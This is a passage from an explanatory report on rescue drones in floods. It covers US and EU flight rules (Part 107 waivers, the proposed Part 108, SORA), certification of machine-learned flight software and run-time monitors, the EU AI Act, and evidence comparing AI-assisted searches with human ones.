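A pilot who flies several drones at once needs a further exception. Zoldi reports that the FAA reviews each system separately and typically approves no more than about four drones per pilot. The applicant must show that adding drones does not make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely. American rescue services can therefore expect to fly far fewer than ten drones per pilot, although a ten-drone search by one person looked possible in theory when each drone needed little attention.

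John Meehan, an FAA official quoted by Zoldi, objects to agencies that use waivers to "transfer the risk" from their officers to bystanders. His objection is reasonable when a drone flies over a busy street so that police can stay in their cars. It is weaker when the drone flies over people on a roof in a flood, because it may save them, but it still applies fully to anyone the drone flies over on the way there.

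### What would Part 108 change?

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would replace case-by-case waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight with two standing approvals. An operator could get a permit fairly quickly for lower-risk flights. Flights with larger drones, with larger fleets or over more densely populated areas would require a certificate. To get one, the operator would need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal way of finding and correcting hazards.

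The permit for "civic interest" flights would cover most rescue work. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), it would allow up to 25 active drones of no more than 110 pounds (50 kg) each and would require a government contract. Volunteer groups that arrive on their own after a flood would presumably need to find an agency willing to sign one. The cargo drones that carried 100 kg loads in Guangxi would be too heavy for this permit. News/Media Alliance's *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking* reports that permits would last 24 months, while certificates would not expire but would bring frequent FAA inspections.

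The proposal would limit where each operator could fly according to population density, using five categories that range from remote land (Category 1) to the centres of major cities (Category 5). Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* explains that permit holders could fly in areas up to Category 3, and that Categories 4 and 5 would require a certificate. Drones could fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts or crowded parks. Because the categories are based on a population map, they could be badly wrong during a flood.

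Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people, so lifts like those in Guangxi, which Chinese rules also forbid, would remain illegal for an American operator.

Two requirements in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* could be hard to meet in a flood. Drones would have to operate from locations chosen in advance, with controlled access, but these sites may be under water. Operators would also have to ensure adequate communications coverage in the area and have a procedure for a lost link. If phone masts were down, a flood service would need radio relays or a satellite connection.

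The reporting rules may be the most useful part for safety. Operators would tell the FAA how many hours each drone had flown and report unplanned landings, lost links and losses of control. The FAA could then calculate failure rates for each model, although it would also need weather records to calculate a rate for flights in heavy rain.

The FAA has already missed several deadlines for the final Part 108 rule. An executive order called for the rule by early 2026, on 1 February according to DroneXL (2026) or 2 April according to DLA Piper. Congress set another deadline 16 months after the proposal, on 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory review office had received the final text on 10 July and was still holding it on 3 December. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*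 that the text was not yet public, so the final rule may differ from the proposal.

### Who should give way?

Today, a drone under Part 107 gives way to everyone. The proposal would reverse this for some encounters. In its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the FAA explains that a Part 108 drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless at least one of these conditions applied:

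- the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative
- the encounter was in the busier controlled airspace around major airports (Classes B and C)
- the crewed aircraft was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the drone was over a Category 5 area

Drones would be required to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting only when flying in Class B and C airspace or over Category 5 areas. Most rural floods occur outside these places. The pilot of a helicopter without a working transmitter, flying low along a rural river, would have to avoid a drone that might have no means of detecting the helicopter.

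Pilots' associations, balloonists and agricultural pilots objected, according to DLA Piper (2025). The agricultural pilots' association (NAAA) wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the rule's provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. They have a strong case, because a pilot can only avoid what they can see. At 500 metres, a drone 80 cm across looks about as wide as a 1 mm dot held 60 cm from the eye. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second would cover that distance in 10 seconds, and the pilot may be watching the trees or looking for survivors.

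Rescue agencies and the drone industry also have a strong case for routine approval. AUVSI, the industry association, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that waivers have allowed new uses of drones but have stopped those uses from growing. A flood service that relies on waivers loses time finding out what is legal while the water is rising. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, argues that Part 108 could transform emergency response. But the FAA could grant routine approval without giving drones right of way over anyone.

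More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation on this subject for two weeks. Many commenters wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry ADS-B or a cheaper, portable transmitter. A smaller group wanted drones to carry equipment that detects other aircraft, because they thought drone operators should bear more of the cost of sharing airspace. Others replied that this equipment was too expensive and of unproven value. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

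Portable transmitters look more practical for floods, because a relief operation has a limited number of helicopters and the coordinator could lend a transmitter to any crew without one. Hills can still block the signal at low altitude, so drone and helicopter crews would also need to agree on flying heights and share a radio channel. Helicopter crews would still not see the drones on their ADS-B displays, because Part 107 forbids drones to transmit ADS-B without special permission. The rule is presumably meant to keep thousands of small drones from cluttering the system, but the FAA could permit transmission for the few drones working in one disaster area.

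The proposal would accept only drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and no such agreement for drones exists. Many rescue agencies told the FAA that this would exclude most of the drones they fly, DLA Piper reports. An agency might have to replace its whole fleet to use the proposal's simpler permit.

### The European Union's three categories

EU Implementing Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk. Flights in the open category need no prior approval. This category covers drones under 25 kg that stay within sight, no more than 120 metres above the ground, and away from assemblies of people. The required distance from bystanders depends on the drone's weight and design.

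A flight that breaks any of these limits usually belongs to the specific category. The operator assesses the risk and applies to the national aviation authority for permission. Operators with a strong safety organisation can earn a certificate that lets them approve some of their own flights. The certified category is for the highest-risk flights, such as those that carry passengers or those over assemblies of people with a drone 3 metres or more across. Its requirements resemble those for crewed aircraft.

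A private company or independent charity that wants to search a flooded town beyond the pilot's sight needs permission in the specific category. Applicants usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, the group of regulators behind the automation scale. For a drone less than 1 metre across with a top speed of at most 25 metres per second, the current version, SORA 2.5, works roughly as follows.

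First, the operator looks up a ground risk class from the population density. A town with 1,000 residents per square kilometre is in class 5. Each class carries about ten times the risk of the one below. The operator then subtracts credits for safety measures. A well-tested parachute lowers the class by one, which roughly matches the ninefold reduction in risk calculated earlier. SORA also gives credit when most people are indoors, but a flood operator shouldn't claim it for residents who have climbed onto their roofs.

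The operator then rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft from ARC-a, the lowest, to ARC-d. Low flight in uncontrolled airspace is normally ARC-b over countryside and ARC-c over a town. A table combines the air and ground ratings into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which sets how much evidence the operator has to provide. Each level also corresponds to a target limit on how often the drone may go out of control.

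| Step | Flooded farmland | Flooded town | Directly over a crowded roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 5–50 | 500–5,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| With a parachute | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-c |
| SAIL | II | IV | V |
| Target for loss of control | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |

An operator would need 30,000 flight hours without a failure to show the town figure from flight records alone. In practice, operators also rely on design evidence. At SAIL IV, the authority will normally expect EASA to have reviewed the design. At SAIL V, the drone needs a full design certificate, which few small rescue drones have.

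The roof column depends on how finely the operator maps the population. The ten people on a roof in the earlier example had a density of 200,000 per square kilometre. Averaged over a square 200 metres on each side, their density is only 250, which falls in class 4. An operator could therefore follow the method and still overlook the place where a falling drone is most likely to hit someone. The operator would do better to keep the roof outside the flight area and its safety margin, which should be at least about 60 metres wide on the ground for a drone flying at 60 metres.

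The air rating has a similar weakness. It reflects ordinary traffic, but a flood brings in rescue helicopters, which an airspace closure doesn't keep out. The operator would also need a way to detect other aircraft, with stricter requirements at ARC-c than at ARC-b. Preparing this evidence takes far longer than a flood lasts, so the permission is useful only to operators who already have it.

### When the state runs the search

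Most official flood searches in the EU do not go through this process. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic aviation law, excludes search and rescue, firefighting, police work and similar services when a member state controls and takes responsibility for them. The flight must be in the public interest, and a public authority or someone acting on its behalf must carry it out. A charity may qualify for the exclusion if the authority in charge sends it to search a river, but not if it decides to search on its own.

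Despite the exclusion, member states must still have due regard to the law's safety objectives and, where appropriate, keep these aircraft safely apart from others. They can also choose to apply the common rules to state flights. In France, a national order from December 2020 lets crews on these missions depart from the ordinary rules when the mission requires it. In Germany, the air traffic regulation (LuftVO) exempts public authorities, and organisations with safety duties in accidents and disasters, from needing permission for their drone flights. The federal civil protection office publishes recommendations on training and operations, but they are not a licence.

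Britain kept the three categories when it left the EU, and since April 2025 the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has used its own version of SORA. Police and fire services generally fly under a CAA authorisation. The CAA also has a policy for flights beyond the pilot's sight that stay very close to buildings and other structures, where crewed aircraft rarely go. This policy resembles the American shielded waiver and has the same weakness when helicopters are flying low.

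### One flood in two countries

Suppose a family is on a roof 3 km downstream from a fire crew. The crew has a 4 kg drone with a parachute and an ADS-B receiver. The area has no controlled airspace, but the authorities have closed it to ordinary traffic. An American fire department that uses Part 107 could proceed like this:

1. Before the flood season, it gets the shielded waiver, opens an SGI account and confirms with the FAA that its drone is suitable for flight over people.
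2. On the day, the pilot checks the weather and the airspace closure. The department phones for emergency approval to fly inside the closed area and agrees heights with the helicopter coordinator.
3. The first flight stays in sight, below 400 feet and clear of people. Apart from the approval to enter the closed area, it needs no special permission.
4. When the river bends behind trees, the pilot uses the waiver to continue out of sight for up to a mile, provided that the emergency approval allows this too. The drone stays low, and the pilot gives way to any helicopter.
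5. The roof is almost two miles away, so the pilot has to move closer or the department has to request approval for a longer flight. Part 107 lets a pilot fly from a moving boat over a sparsely populated area, which may be quicker than waiting.
6. At the roof, the waiver allows the drone to hover overhead, though filming from the side is safer. The crew can drop a life jacket if doing so doesn't create an undue hazard.
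7. If the drone seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other property, the pilot must report it to the FAA within ten days.

A German fire service could launch a drone as soon as the incident commander ordered the flight. It would not need a SORA or a waiver, and no fixed limit would keep the drone within a mile. The commander would still have to agree on heights and a radio channel with the helicopter crews, and decide whether a flight beyond sight was safe enough. A farmer who offered to help with a spraying drone would not have the same exemptions when acting alone, but might be able to fly under the fire service's supervision.

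The German crew would probably reach the family sooner. Its drone could also legally fly without a parachute or a receiver, because the fire service mostly decides what equipment to use. The American waiver takes longer to obtain and is less flexible, but its equipment list would be sensible for a German service to adopt. The parachute and receiver wouldn't delay the launch if they were already on the drone.

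## How can flight software that learned from data be certified?

Aviation regulators approve ordinary flight software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement and testing it. They can't do this with a trained network, because nobody wrote a requirement for the numbers that determine its answers. EASA, the FAA and a joint industry committee have spent years looking for other ways to show that such software is safe enough, but in late 2026 none had a finished set of rules.

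Most small rescue drones fly with software that hasn't been approved to aviation standards. Part 107 doesn't require an airworthiness certificate, and a detector that only marks pictures for someone on the ground can't make a drone crash. But a detector that helps steer can cause a crash, and a drone that picks its own landing site may land on someone lying in the mud if its detector misses them.

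### How ordinary software gets approved

Both regulators accept the same software standard, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, and requires more evidence as the potential harm increases. A failure at level E has no effect on safety, one at level C is major but survivable, and one at level A could destroy the aircraft.

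Take the rule that sends a drone home when its battery runs low. Its developers would go through four steps:

1. They write a requirement that anyone can check, such as "when the charge falls to 25%, the drone shall turn back within one second".
2. They write the code and record which lines carry out the requirement. Reviewers follow these links in both directions. A requirement with no code is a missing function, and code with no requirement might do something nobody asked for.
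3. They test the program with readings of 26%, 25% and 24%, and with an impossible reading such as 140%.
4. They measure how much of the code the tests ran. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line never ran, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose.

These steps check the code against the requirement, but they can't correct a faulty battery reading.

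### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A requirement for a landing-site detector might be "choose firm, level ground at least 3 metres across with nobody on it". A person could check any photograph against that requirement, but developers then have difficulty breaking it down into instructions that a programmer can code.

"Recognise a person in muddy water" is also hard to break down into detailed rules. A programmer could start with "mark any oval, skin-coloured patch 7 to 18 pixels wide", but this would mark a peeled log and miss a face covered in mud. Each exception would need further exceptions. Training a network on labelled pictures avoids this work, but it leaves the developers with no detailed requirements to trace.

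The later steps then fail too, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company. No reviewer could trace the phrase "with nobody on it" to particular weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small detector like YOLO11n has about 2.6 million weights.

The coverage measure also becomes meaningless. Every picture passes through the whole network, so a single photograph of an empty field can give 100% coverage without testing how the detector handles people.

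Moving the network from the powerful computers used for training to the small one on the drone can also introduce errors. Developers may round the weights to save memory, for example, which could lower a confidence score from 0.51 to 0.49. If the threshold is 0.5, the drone would then ignore a person whom the original network would have marked.

### What could replace the missing requirements?

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which broadly requires developers to show that they found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on pictures it has not seen. For the landing-site detector, this would start with a statement of the operating conditions precise enough for a crew to check, such as "daylight, 10 to 60 metres above the ground, camera pointing straight down, less than 4 mm of rain an hour" rather than "flooded areas". EASA left developers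 to work out how to write such statements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method.

Next, the developers compare their pictures with those conditions. Suppose they divide height into four bands, light into three, rain into three and ground into four types, such as grass, paving, mud and shallow water. That makes 144 combinations. With 700 photographs, they would average fewer than five for each, and many combinations would probably have none, because people take more pictures in good weather. The developers must then collect more pictures or narrow the conditions. This check can find gaps only in the categories that somebody thought of, so it would miss a lack of pictures of a tarpaulin that may have a person under it if nobody had listed that category.

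The developers then test the network on separate pictures and calculate how wrong the result could be. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance calls for a numerical bound on performance with new inputs. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, treats the network as a sealed box:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test pictures and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 pictures, the second term is 3.9 percentage points. If the detector made an unsafe choice in 2% of the tests, its true rate is probably below 5.9%. With 10,000 pictures, the limit falls to 3.2%.

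The formula assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what the drone will encounter, but nobody can sample future floods. Bounds calculated from the training pictures alone are usually far weaker. For a network with more weights than training pictures, the classical formulas often give an upper limit of 100% on the error rate. EASA's MLEAP research project worked on such guarantees and on how to show that data are representative (EASA, 2024).

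Even 3.2% is far from the reliability that aviation expects. If every unsafe landing choice counted as a failure, one failure in 10,000 hours of 25-minute flights would mean one unsafe choice in 24,000 landings. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/n rule, the detector would have to be tested on 72,000 different sites without making an unsafe choice. Testing it on photographs is easier than landing at each site, but it's hard to imagine anyone collecting photographs of 72,000 flooded sites.

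In the last step, which continues after approval, the drone has to detect when it leaves the stated conditions. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (2025), also from the German Aerospace Center, uses one model of the operating conditions for development, simulation and monitoring. Detection is easy for anything the drone can measure. For example, a light sensor can detect dusk and a laser rangefinder can check the height. A new kind of debris is much harder to detect, because a picture can have familiar colours and brightness and still contain an obstacle that was not in the network's training data.

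EASA would not let a network keep learning during flights. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that developers should retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. This rules out a detector that adjusts itself to the local mud as it flies over a flood. The restriction seems right because a detector that learned from its own unchecked detections could learn to miss people, though crews would badly want that adjustment at a new site.

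### How far have the rules got?

EASA has chosen to write general guidance before approving many applications. It classes AI by how much the software does without a person. At Level 1 the software assists, at Level 2 it may act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with limited or no intervention (EASA, 2026). A learned planner with a pilot watching would probably be at Level 2. Losing the link would in effect move it to Level 3, because nobody could intervene.

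EASA published its first proposed AI requirements in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they are general, and a second proposal will apply them to particular fields of aviation. In June 2026, the agency also released broader draft technical guidance, which covers Level 3 for the first time (EASA, 2026).

The FAA accepted that aviation lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* therefore starts with individual projects, using existing processes where they work and case-by-case agreements where they don't. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins supplied the network's operating conditions,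 training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the regulations.

That precedent is useful, but it covers an easy case. The network replaces a slow conventional calculation, so testers can compare its output with the correct answer. The software was also put at level D because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Testers have no such calculation for checking a person detector, and when a drone lands without a link, no pilot can step in if the software makes a poor choice.

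The industry committee is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which both regulators could adopt as they did DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a planned publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft with a later date.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
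| EASA's first AI proposal | Comments closed in March; replies still pending in September | General requirements for AI that assists or works with people |
| EASA's draft guidance, Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning |
| FAA roadmap | Version I, from July 2024 | Principles, with methods agreed case by case |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, up to level C |

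The first edition of the industry standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before the flight. Many learned route planners use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. The committee plans a paper on reinforcement learning for June 2027. The level C limit matters more for rescue, because software whose failure could kill someone would normally need level A or B.

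According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. It wants applicants to measure properties such as the expected error and how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly. This is a fair criticism, since good records of data collection don't show whether the network can find people in a river. But no test set contains every kind of flood, so the records are also needed to show which kinds the developers left out.

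A system that detects other aircraft may be the first demanding case for certification. Daedalean trained a network to spot nearby aircraft in camera images, which a search drone would need to do if a helicopter was not broadcasting its position. AIN (2025) reported that the company expected level C approval from both regulators by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that EASA's AI programme manager later thought an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September account of its AI work mentions no such approval.

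More autonomous systems may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. He was not discussing drones in particular, and they could be approved sooner because many of their flights put fewer people at risk. In June 2026, the US government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still described uncertainty about how to certify learned software for flight control and collision avoidance.

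### A simple rule above a learned planner

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and limit what it can make the drone do. One way is a run-time monitor, a small conventional program that checks the network's commands and takes over when they break a fixed rule. Britain's Military Aviation Authority concluded in 2025 that it could not prescribe a fix for AI's assurance problems that did not include this kind of protection in the surrounding system.

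Suppose a drone is 50 metres from a flooded building and 60 metres up, the highest it may fly that day. Its detector marks something on the roof. The learned planner proposes to descend to 15 metres above the roof, 10 metres from its edge, to get a sharper picture. The monitor has three rules for flight near any building on its map:

- stay at least 30 metres from the building, measured along the ground
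- stay at least 30 metres above its roof
- fly no faster than 5 metres per second

The team bases the first limit on how far a drone could travel sideways after a failure. A drone that loses power at 60 metres takes 3.5 seconds to fall, and at 5 metres per second it travels up to 17.5 metres sideways in that time. If the monitor needs half a second to react, the drone covers another 2.5 metres, and its estimated position may be off by 5 metres. The total is 25 metres, which the team rounds up to a limit of 30 to allow for wind.

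The monitor receives the planner's proposal before the autopilot does. The new position would break two of the rules, so the monitor rejects the proposal and holds the drone where it is. The pilot gets an alert with the reason and can zoom in from the current position. The monitor also compares the drone's actual position with the limits ten times a second, because a gust could push it towards the building. If that happens, the monitor steers the drone directly away.

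Conventional approval works well for this program because each comparison traces to one written rule, and testers can try distances of 29, 30 and 31 metres. Even the strict level A coverage condition needs only four tests, one with all three rules satisfied and one for each rule broken alone.

The monitor guarantees that the planner can't make the drone breach the limits, however badly the planner was trained. The guarantee depends on an accurate position reading, a map that includes the building, and a drone that can still fly where the monitor sends it. The manufacturer can retrain the planner without proving the monitor's logic again, which avoids part of the retesting that updates otherwise require.

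The monitor can greatly improve reliability. If the planner proposes a dangerous move once in 10 hours and the monitor fails to stop one in 10,000 of them, a dangerous move gets through once in 100,000 hours. But this calculation holds only if the two programs fail independently. A satellite positioning error of 40 metres would give both programs the wrong position, so the monitor should have its own sensors.

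Designers could also use the monitor to get around the level C limit, by building it to a higher level and arguing that the planner's mistakes can no longer kill anyone. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that neither regulator lowers its requirements merely because a network is one part of a larger system, so designers would have to make that case in full.

A monitor can't stop a motor from failing, and it protects only the places on its list. If those places came from the learned detector, the monitor wouldn't protect anyone the detector had missed. It's better to protect every building on the map, whether or not anyone has been seen there, though people on car roofs or in trees would still be unprotected.

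Monitors also cannot detect that the search has missed someone, because they compare measurements such as height, speed and distance with limits, and these all stay normal when the detector overlooks a person. Stopping the search in poor light would reduce the number of misses but would not make the remaining ones easier to notice.

The same rules would block a low approach to drop a life jacket, so the pilot needs a way to override the monitor, preferably one that records each use. Once the pilot overrides the monitor, the guarantee no longer holds.

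### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to software that decides whom to help first, but not to a drone as an aviation product. Article 108 of the Act brings those requirements into aviation law through later rules, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal for that purpose. Manufacturers of learned autopilots therefore have to follow EASA's second proposal more closely than the Act itself.

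Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that assesses emergency calls, decides the order in which police, firefighters or medical teams go out, or sorts patients by urgency. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

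These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, less than a week before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, though the details for drones will still come through aviation rules.

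Real-time Robotics' planned software for reaching the most vulnerable people first would probably count as high-risk in the EU, while a detector that marks everyone it finds and leaves the order of rescue to the commander probably would not. A detector that sorts its marks by confidence falls between the two. It isn't meant to rank victims, but if boat crews work down its list, people covered in mud will tend to come last because the detector is less sure of them. A rescue service would be wise to treat that list as a priority system whatever its legal status.

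EU aviation law excludes state-run searches, but this does not remove duties under the AI Act. A German fire service could fly a learned autopilot under national rules and still have to meet the AI Act for the program that ranks its rescues. Military AI is exempt, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the Act covers it when it is used for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. The Act could therefore cover an army drone lent to a flood response.

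The Act lets civil protection authorities start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation when there is a specific and imminent threat to life, provided they request authorisation during or soon after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system. This would help a service that is offered new software during a flood, though untested software may still fail to find people.

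### Should regulators approve the software or the operation?

A learned planner that is dangerous over a crowded roof may be harmless over an evacuated field. Supporters of approving the operation rather than the software argue that a regulator can control where the drone flies, how high and with what crew, without understanding the network. European drone rules already partly follow this approach. Under SORA, as EASA explains, operators meet the limit on losses of control through procedures and staff as well as design. This approach could let rescue services use new software in low-risk places years before anyone finishes a standard for it.

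Even with operational limits, someone has to show how often the drone goes out of control, and learned flight software affects that rate. Few operators could prove from flight records alone that they meet the stricter SORA targets. For the riskiest flights, EASA also requires a design certificate, so the aircraft itself must still be examined closely. Operational limits also tend to fail in floods, because people climb onto roofs where the plan expected nobody, and a pilot who was supposed to take over can lose the link to the drone.

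The reply is convincing for flights close to people. For a search over open water or evacuated land, with a monitor keeping the drone inside the boundary, approval of the operation seems enough. A planner whose drone can't reach anyone should not need the same proof as a detector used to choose where to land.

Landing after a lost link is the hardest case, because landing without learned software is also dangerous. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. But when a drone has lost both its link and its position, it already comes down with nobody choosing the spot. If one such landing in 50 would hit someone, and a learned detector could steer the drone away from seven in ten of those people, the rate would fall to about one in 170. That would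 still be far worse than one in 24,000, but better than landing without the detector.

A regulator could accept the detector only for that last resort, and only if the operator plans every flight as if the drone had no detector. Otherwise crews might fly closer to people because they trust the drone to land safely, and the benefit could disappear.

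## Do AI-assisted drones do better than human-piloted ones?

That depends on which tasks the software takes over. Software examines images far faster than people do, but there is no good evidence that it misses fewer flood victims. The most direct comparison of search methods tested real rescue teams against simulated drones. Autonomous racing drones have beaten champion pilots, but on courses marked with gates. The best trials of whether drones speed up rescues used human pilots, so they support using drones but don't show whether AI helps.

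### Who is better at spotting a person?

By Murphy and Manzini's estimates in the NDTV article, software examines an image at least 60 times as fast as a person, though not more accurately. They add that people get tired and overlook parts of the pictures, even when a group shares them.

*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) measured how well people find someone who is partly hidden. The study used 4,883 drone pictures of 100 actors, taken from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres, with ten levels of visibility. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, searched each picture with an on-screen magnifying glass and left it over the person. The workers did worse when the person was farther away or more hidden.

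From 30 metres, the workers needed about 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres, while a detector could do it in under a tenth of a second. At those rates, a square kilometre would take a person about two hours and the software under 40 seconds.

The workers had an easier task than a flood team. They knew that every picture contained a person, so they had a reason to keep looking and could guess if they saw nothing. Most pictures from a real search are empty, and the test couldn't measure how often people raise a false alarm over an empty picture or how long they look at one before giving up. Russell Bernal and colleagues also rejected work that showed little sign of searching. However, experienced searchers might do better than online workers.

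The researchers trained a detector on the same collection and tested it on ten actors who were not in the training data. It did very poorly when less than half of the person was visible and the camera was more than 10 metres away. They then adjusted the training to allow for how hard people had found each combination of distance and visibility. This helped most at 70 metres, but 90 metres remained too difficult.

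The two sets of scores don't show whether people or software are better at finding people. A worker had to choose one place in a picture that certainly contained someone, whereas the detector had to decide whether to mark anything and lost points for false marks. Russell Bernal and colleagues cite earlier work by Marušić and colleagues in which people outperformed software on aerial search pictures. Detectors have improved since then, but a standard one found only about half of the people in mountain photographs from unfamiliar places. A fair comparison would give searchers and software the same flood pictures, most with no one in them, and count the misses and false alarms of both.

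### When does a pair do worse than a person alone?

Murphy and Manzini recommend that software rank the images and a person inspect the most promising places. Thornton's 2010 master's thesis at Brigham Young University, *Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, provides some experimental support for this. In the thesis, software marked unusual objects on aerial video from a simulated search. Participants found more of the relevant objects when they could see the marks, and their rate of false detections did not change significantly.

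Thornton's software detected anomalies, so the result may not apply to software trained to detect people. The participants also reviewed the video with the software's marks laid over it, whereas a flood team short of time may look only at the marks. Doing so can give a worse result than using no software.

Suppose a person who looks at every picture finds 60% of the people. The detector marks 54%, about the rate on mountain photographs when a second network on the ground rechecked the marks. The reviewer accepts 90% of the correct marks. The 60% and 90% are invented, but they show how much the arrangement matters:

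| Way of working | People found |
|---|---|
| The reviewer looks at every picture without software | 60% |
| The reviewer looks only at the software's marks | 49% |
| The reviewer looks at every picture with the marks shown, as carefully as before | 76% |
| The reviewer sees the marks but skims the rest, finding one in ten of the unmarked people | 53% |

If the reviewer looks only at the detector's marks, the pair can't find anyone the detector missed. If the reviewer looks at everything, the pair does better than the reviewer alone as long as the reviewer finds at least a quarter of the unmarked people. The 76% is probably optimistic because the calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to find people the detector missed as anyone else, and mud and branches hide people from both. If the reviewer found only 40% of the unmarked people, the pair would find 67% of everyone.

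Having a reviewer look at every picture, including those the software hasn't marked, is the most thorough arrangement, but it saves no time. At ten seconds each, the 8,000 pictures from ten flights take 22 hours to review, with or without marks. In three hours, a reviewer working without the software could look at 1,080 pictures and would find about 8% of the victims, assuming the victims are spread evenly through the pictures. In the same time, the reviewer could check all of the software's marks at two seconds each and find 49%. Finding that many without the software would take 18 hours.

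A service with six reviewers could do those 18 hours of work in three hours. It would then find as many people without the detector as with it, and more if the reviewers kept going. The detector is therefore most useful to a small team in the first hours of a search. Once the team has checked the marks, it should also go through the unmarked pictures, starting with those of places where someone is most likely to be.

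It is harder to predict how much people skim when software helps them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias had experts doing suitable tasks.

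The survey's finding is encouraging for rescue services, whose reviewers badly want to find the missing person. But the survey covers research on software that explains its advice, not drone searches, where reviewers may look for hours at pictures with no one in them.

Reviewers also rarely learn whom they missed, so they have little chance to notice that they are relying on the software too much. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reproduces this lack of feedback in an experiment on drone supervision, in which participants completed 20 trials with an AI assistant and never saw a score. Each participant had one of two assistants, which gave alerts in different ways, so the experiment does not compare supervisors with and without AI.

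Having the reviewer search each picture before seeing the marks might reduce the bias, but it would take longer. A team with enough people could instead give some of the pictures to a reviewer who never sees the marks, and compare what reviewers find with and without them.

### Can software search better than a rescue team?

*From Human Teams to Autonomous Swarms* (Bialas et al., 2026) compared how a ground team, a ground team with a drone, and a swarm of drones with no human control searched for a target. The swarm found the target significantly faster than both kinds of team and covered more ground.

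The rescue teams were real and responded to simulated callouts outdoors, in a controlled setting and with actual equipment. The swarm was simulated, and its drones learned to cooperate by reinforcement learning in a three-dimensional environment they could only partly see.

This difference makes the swarm's lead hard to interpret. Real searchers lose time to uneven ground, misunderstood radio messages and flat batteries, which a simulation may leave out. Preparation alone can cancel much of that lead. In a 2018 field trial, described below, participants reported that the drone teams took longer than the ground teams on most steps, including planning and moving between search areas.

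Some of the swarm's advantage could also come from having several aircraft, and a rescue service might gain that part by sending more pilots. To isolate the effect of the software, Bialas and colleagues could have had human pilots control the same number of simulated drones, or flown the swarm over the ground that the teams had searched. The result is a good reason to build the swarm and test it outdoors, but not to replace a crew with it.

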